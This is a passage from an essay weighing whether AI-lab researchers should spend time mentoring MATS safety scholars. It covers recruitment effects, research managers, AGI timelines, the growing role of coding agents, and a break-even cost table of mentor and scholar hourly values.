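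MATS has since broadened to seven tracks, including policy and governance, and founding and field-building. But lab researchers mostly supervise work close to their own, so the wider choice of tracks changes little within a lab stream.

Steering affects how much credit mentoring deserves for recruits. If a scholar joins DeepMind instead of METR, DeepMind gains a researcher, but AI safety gains only the difference in the value of the scholar's work at the two jobs. Labs can also staff safety work in other ways. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tallies where its researchers directed their effort. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), safety and alignment contributions rose 77% from January to September 2026. OpenAI attributed this to both new hires and existing staff moving into safety.

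Mentoring is also unlikely to supply the people Shah said he was short of, those who can get a known fix into a production model. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the talent they needed, and found that labs fill such roles largely from their own engineers, who already know the company's systems. Scholars are better placed for research jobs, so a lab that needs engineers gets less from the recruits its researchers train.

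### What someone else can do

A mentor could also keep the scholars and hand over some of the work. Research managers already do part of it. In Ethan Perez's pilot, the research manager asked each scholar every week about progress, bottlenecks, computing needs and feedback for Perez. The pilot went so well that MATS made research management its main form of support the following winter.

Research managers saved the median mentor only four hours over ten weeks that winter, or 24 minutes a week. The mean was 8.9 hours, so a few mentors gained much more. When MATS asked mentors whether they would have spent the extra time on their scholars without research managers, 57% said "probably not". So research managers often gave scholars help they would otherwise have gone without, which is valuable but doesn't free much of the mentor's time.

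There's also a limit to what a research manager can take over. One mentor was glad to have help with the structure of a scholar's reports because it left the mentor more time for the content. But 40% of mentors with a research manager said the manager would benefit from more research experience. A manager may be able to tell that a project is stuck but not know whether to abandon it.

Selection is easier to hand over, at least for mentors who don't insist on their own test. In Winter 2023-24, MATS had enough outside coding tests for only 20 to 32% of each empirical mentor's applicants, so mentors read every application to decide who should get one. They no longer have to do this because MATS now has its own assessments. The coding assessment alone takes applicants 3 to 5 hours.

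Shared streams, like those at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, spread some of the remaining work. Mentors can share an application process and cover each other's meetings when someone has a deadline. But each project still needs a supervisor. Eleven mentors with one project each may find the work easy to fit in, while their employer loses about as many hours in total as if they had run separate streams.

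A lab could save more time by changing which of its staff mentor. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that people who want mentorship should approach junior researchers more often, such as someone who joined his team in the last six months. He said they are more likely to have free time and can often give "quite good mentorship". They also have more to gain from practice in managing people. But they have had less time to develop research taste, and MATS alumni got less from mentors with little mentoring experience. A new researcher could handle the weekly meetings, with a senior colleague joining only when the project might change direction.

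A senior researcher's recommendation is harder to replace. In the talent interviews, employers gave little weight to ordinary academic references, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". They trusted detailed judgements from AI safety researchers they knew. A mentor has to see a scholar's work closely to give that kind of judgement, so one who delegates nearly everything will have less to say. Some employers thought even three months was too short to tell whether someone could work independently.

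Labs can also make mentoring part of the job. In the Anthropic Fellows Program, for example, Anthropic researchers supervise people from outside the company on safety projects. They don't need to fit mentoring into evenings or justify it as a side project, and the company can choose topics it wants to pursue. Mentoring still takes time from other work, but the employer has decided the time is well spent. A lab that already runs such a programme has less reason to release the same staff for MATS as well, unless MATS finds people the lab's own programme would miss.

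### How soon the work pays off

Even good mentoring is of little use if the results arrive after the decisions they were meant to inform. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that AI safety researchers should spread their effort across time horizons because nobody knows when AGI will arrive. He would put quite a lot into work that would help if AGI came very soon, some into work that becomes useful after six months or more, and probably some into work that takes at least five years.

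Mentoring fits more than one of these categories. A 12-week project can produce a usable result within a few months, though a paper often also needs the extension. The benefit of training a new researcher comes later. Arthur Conmy was already an experienced researcher when he became Nanda's scholar, and he still took about two years to become a team lead. Most scholars will probably take longer.

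In January 2026, Kidd said in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that his central estimate for AGI was 2033 and that he took seriously a 20% chance of its arrival by 2028. If AGI arrives in 2033, a scholar who starts in January 2027 has about six years to become an experienced researcher and mentor others, but if it arrives by 2028, the project itself may be most of what the mentor gets. Kidd also wanted MATS to give extra weight to early scenarios, because they leave less time to prepare and may be more dangerous. This favours projects that a lab could use soon and weakens any case for mentoring that relies on scholars' later careers.

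### Will AI agents do the scholars' work?

AI agents already do much of the scholars' coding and could change the value of mentoring before then. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed, without human help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the increase may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

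According to EconoTimes, OpenAI estimated that agents' success rates from August to mid-October were 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models. Agents were least reliable at this coding, which is close to the production work that outsiders can't do for a lab either.

One could infer that a researcher with good taste should now direct agents instead of scholars. Agents are available at any hour, don't need months of training and, inside a lab, can work on unreleased models. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that, in a survey of 101 people, the median OpenAI researcher would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If researchers would trade colleagues for agents, they might trade scholars even more readily.

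Agents may also let each scholar do more with the same advice. A pair of scholars who once tested one idea between weekly meetings may now test several, so a mentor who steers them away from a bad idea saves more work. Scholars can also spend the week checking what the agents produce. If an agent fails on half its longer tasks, somebody has to catch the failures. If that falls to the lab researcher, directing agents could take more of their time than a 90-minute meeting.

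The evidence so far favours the second inference, if the scholars have good judgement. OpenAI's researchers still criticised their agents' research judgement, and *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* calls poor performance on open-ended work an unresolved bottleneck. In the talent interviews, senior engineers used AI tools far better than junior ones, who often accepted bad code without noticing. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years, and more people with research taste. Mentoring a scholar who mainly wants to run somebody else's experiments is therefore becoming a worse use of a mentor's time, while mentoring one who is close to choosing good experiments may be a better use than before.

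MATS calls researchers who develop an existing agenda through experiments "iterators" and those who create new agendas "connectors". Iterators have been in greatest demand, but according to The Cognitive Revolution this is starting to change as organisations grow and coding agents make engineering easier.

People may not keep this advantage. OpenAI researchers credited humans with the ideas they sampled from GPT-6 Astra's development, but said the company's coding agent, Codex, helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an advantage in ideas. If agents soon acquire good research taste, spending several years training someone to advise others may not be worthwhile.

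Supervisors are still scarce, even at organisations with money to hire. A scholar who learns to supervise helps relieve the shortage, but only if it lasts until they are ready.

### A break-even example

In MATS's Winter 2023-24 survey, a mentor's hour was valued at $690 and a scholar's at $160. At those values, a 90-minute meeting costs $1,035 of the mentor's time, and two scholars working 40 hours each produce $12,800 of work in a week. The meeting therefore pays for itself if it raises the value of that work by about 8%, which is equivalent to saving the pair one week in twelve.

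Mentors also spend time on selection, messages and comments on drafts. If that work brings their total time to three times the length of the meeting, the cost rises to $3,105 and the required improvement to about 24%. Meeting scholars separately also raises the cost. A mentor who spends two hours a week with one scholar, the median in that winter's survey, would need to improve that scholar's work by about 22% before counting anything else.

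The $690 includes no premium for lab staff, because the survey covered other mentors too. If an hour of a lab researcher's time is worth two or three times as much, the required improvement rises in proportion:

| Value of a mentor's hour | Meeting only (1.5 hours a week) | All mentoring work (4.5 hours a week) |
|---|---|---|
| $690 | 8% | 24% |
| $1,380 | 16% | 49% |
| $2,070 | 24% | 73% |

The improvement is relative to what the pair would have achieved without this mentor. If they would otherwise have had no mentor, 24% seems achievable, since abandoning one dead end could save them several weeks. It would be much harder to achieve if a good outside mentor was available, though that mentor's time is valuable too.

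If agents doubled the value of a scholar's hour and left the mentor's unchanged, the required improvements would halve. But lab researchers use agents too, often several at once, so their hours may also have become more valuable. If both values doubled, the required improvements would stay the same.

These hourly values are rough because only about 15 mentors put a value on their research manager's help, and their answers also covered benefits other than time. Dividing the median grant by the median hours gained gives $750 an hour for mentors and $100 an hour for scholars. At those rates, the required improvement is 14% for the meeting alone and 42% for all the work.

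The median scholar said that research management increased how much they accomplished by 10%, which gives a rough comparison for the benefit of mentorship. Scholars generally rated mentorship as a larger part of the programme's value, so a good mentor could plausibly increase output by more than 10%. That would cover the cost of the meeting at $690 an hour, but the survey can't show whether a typical mentor reaches 24%. The calculation also leaves out later benefits, such as a good hire or a scholar who goes on to mentor others, which could matter more than anything the pair produces in twelve weeks.
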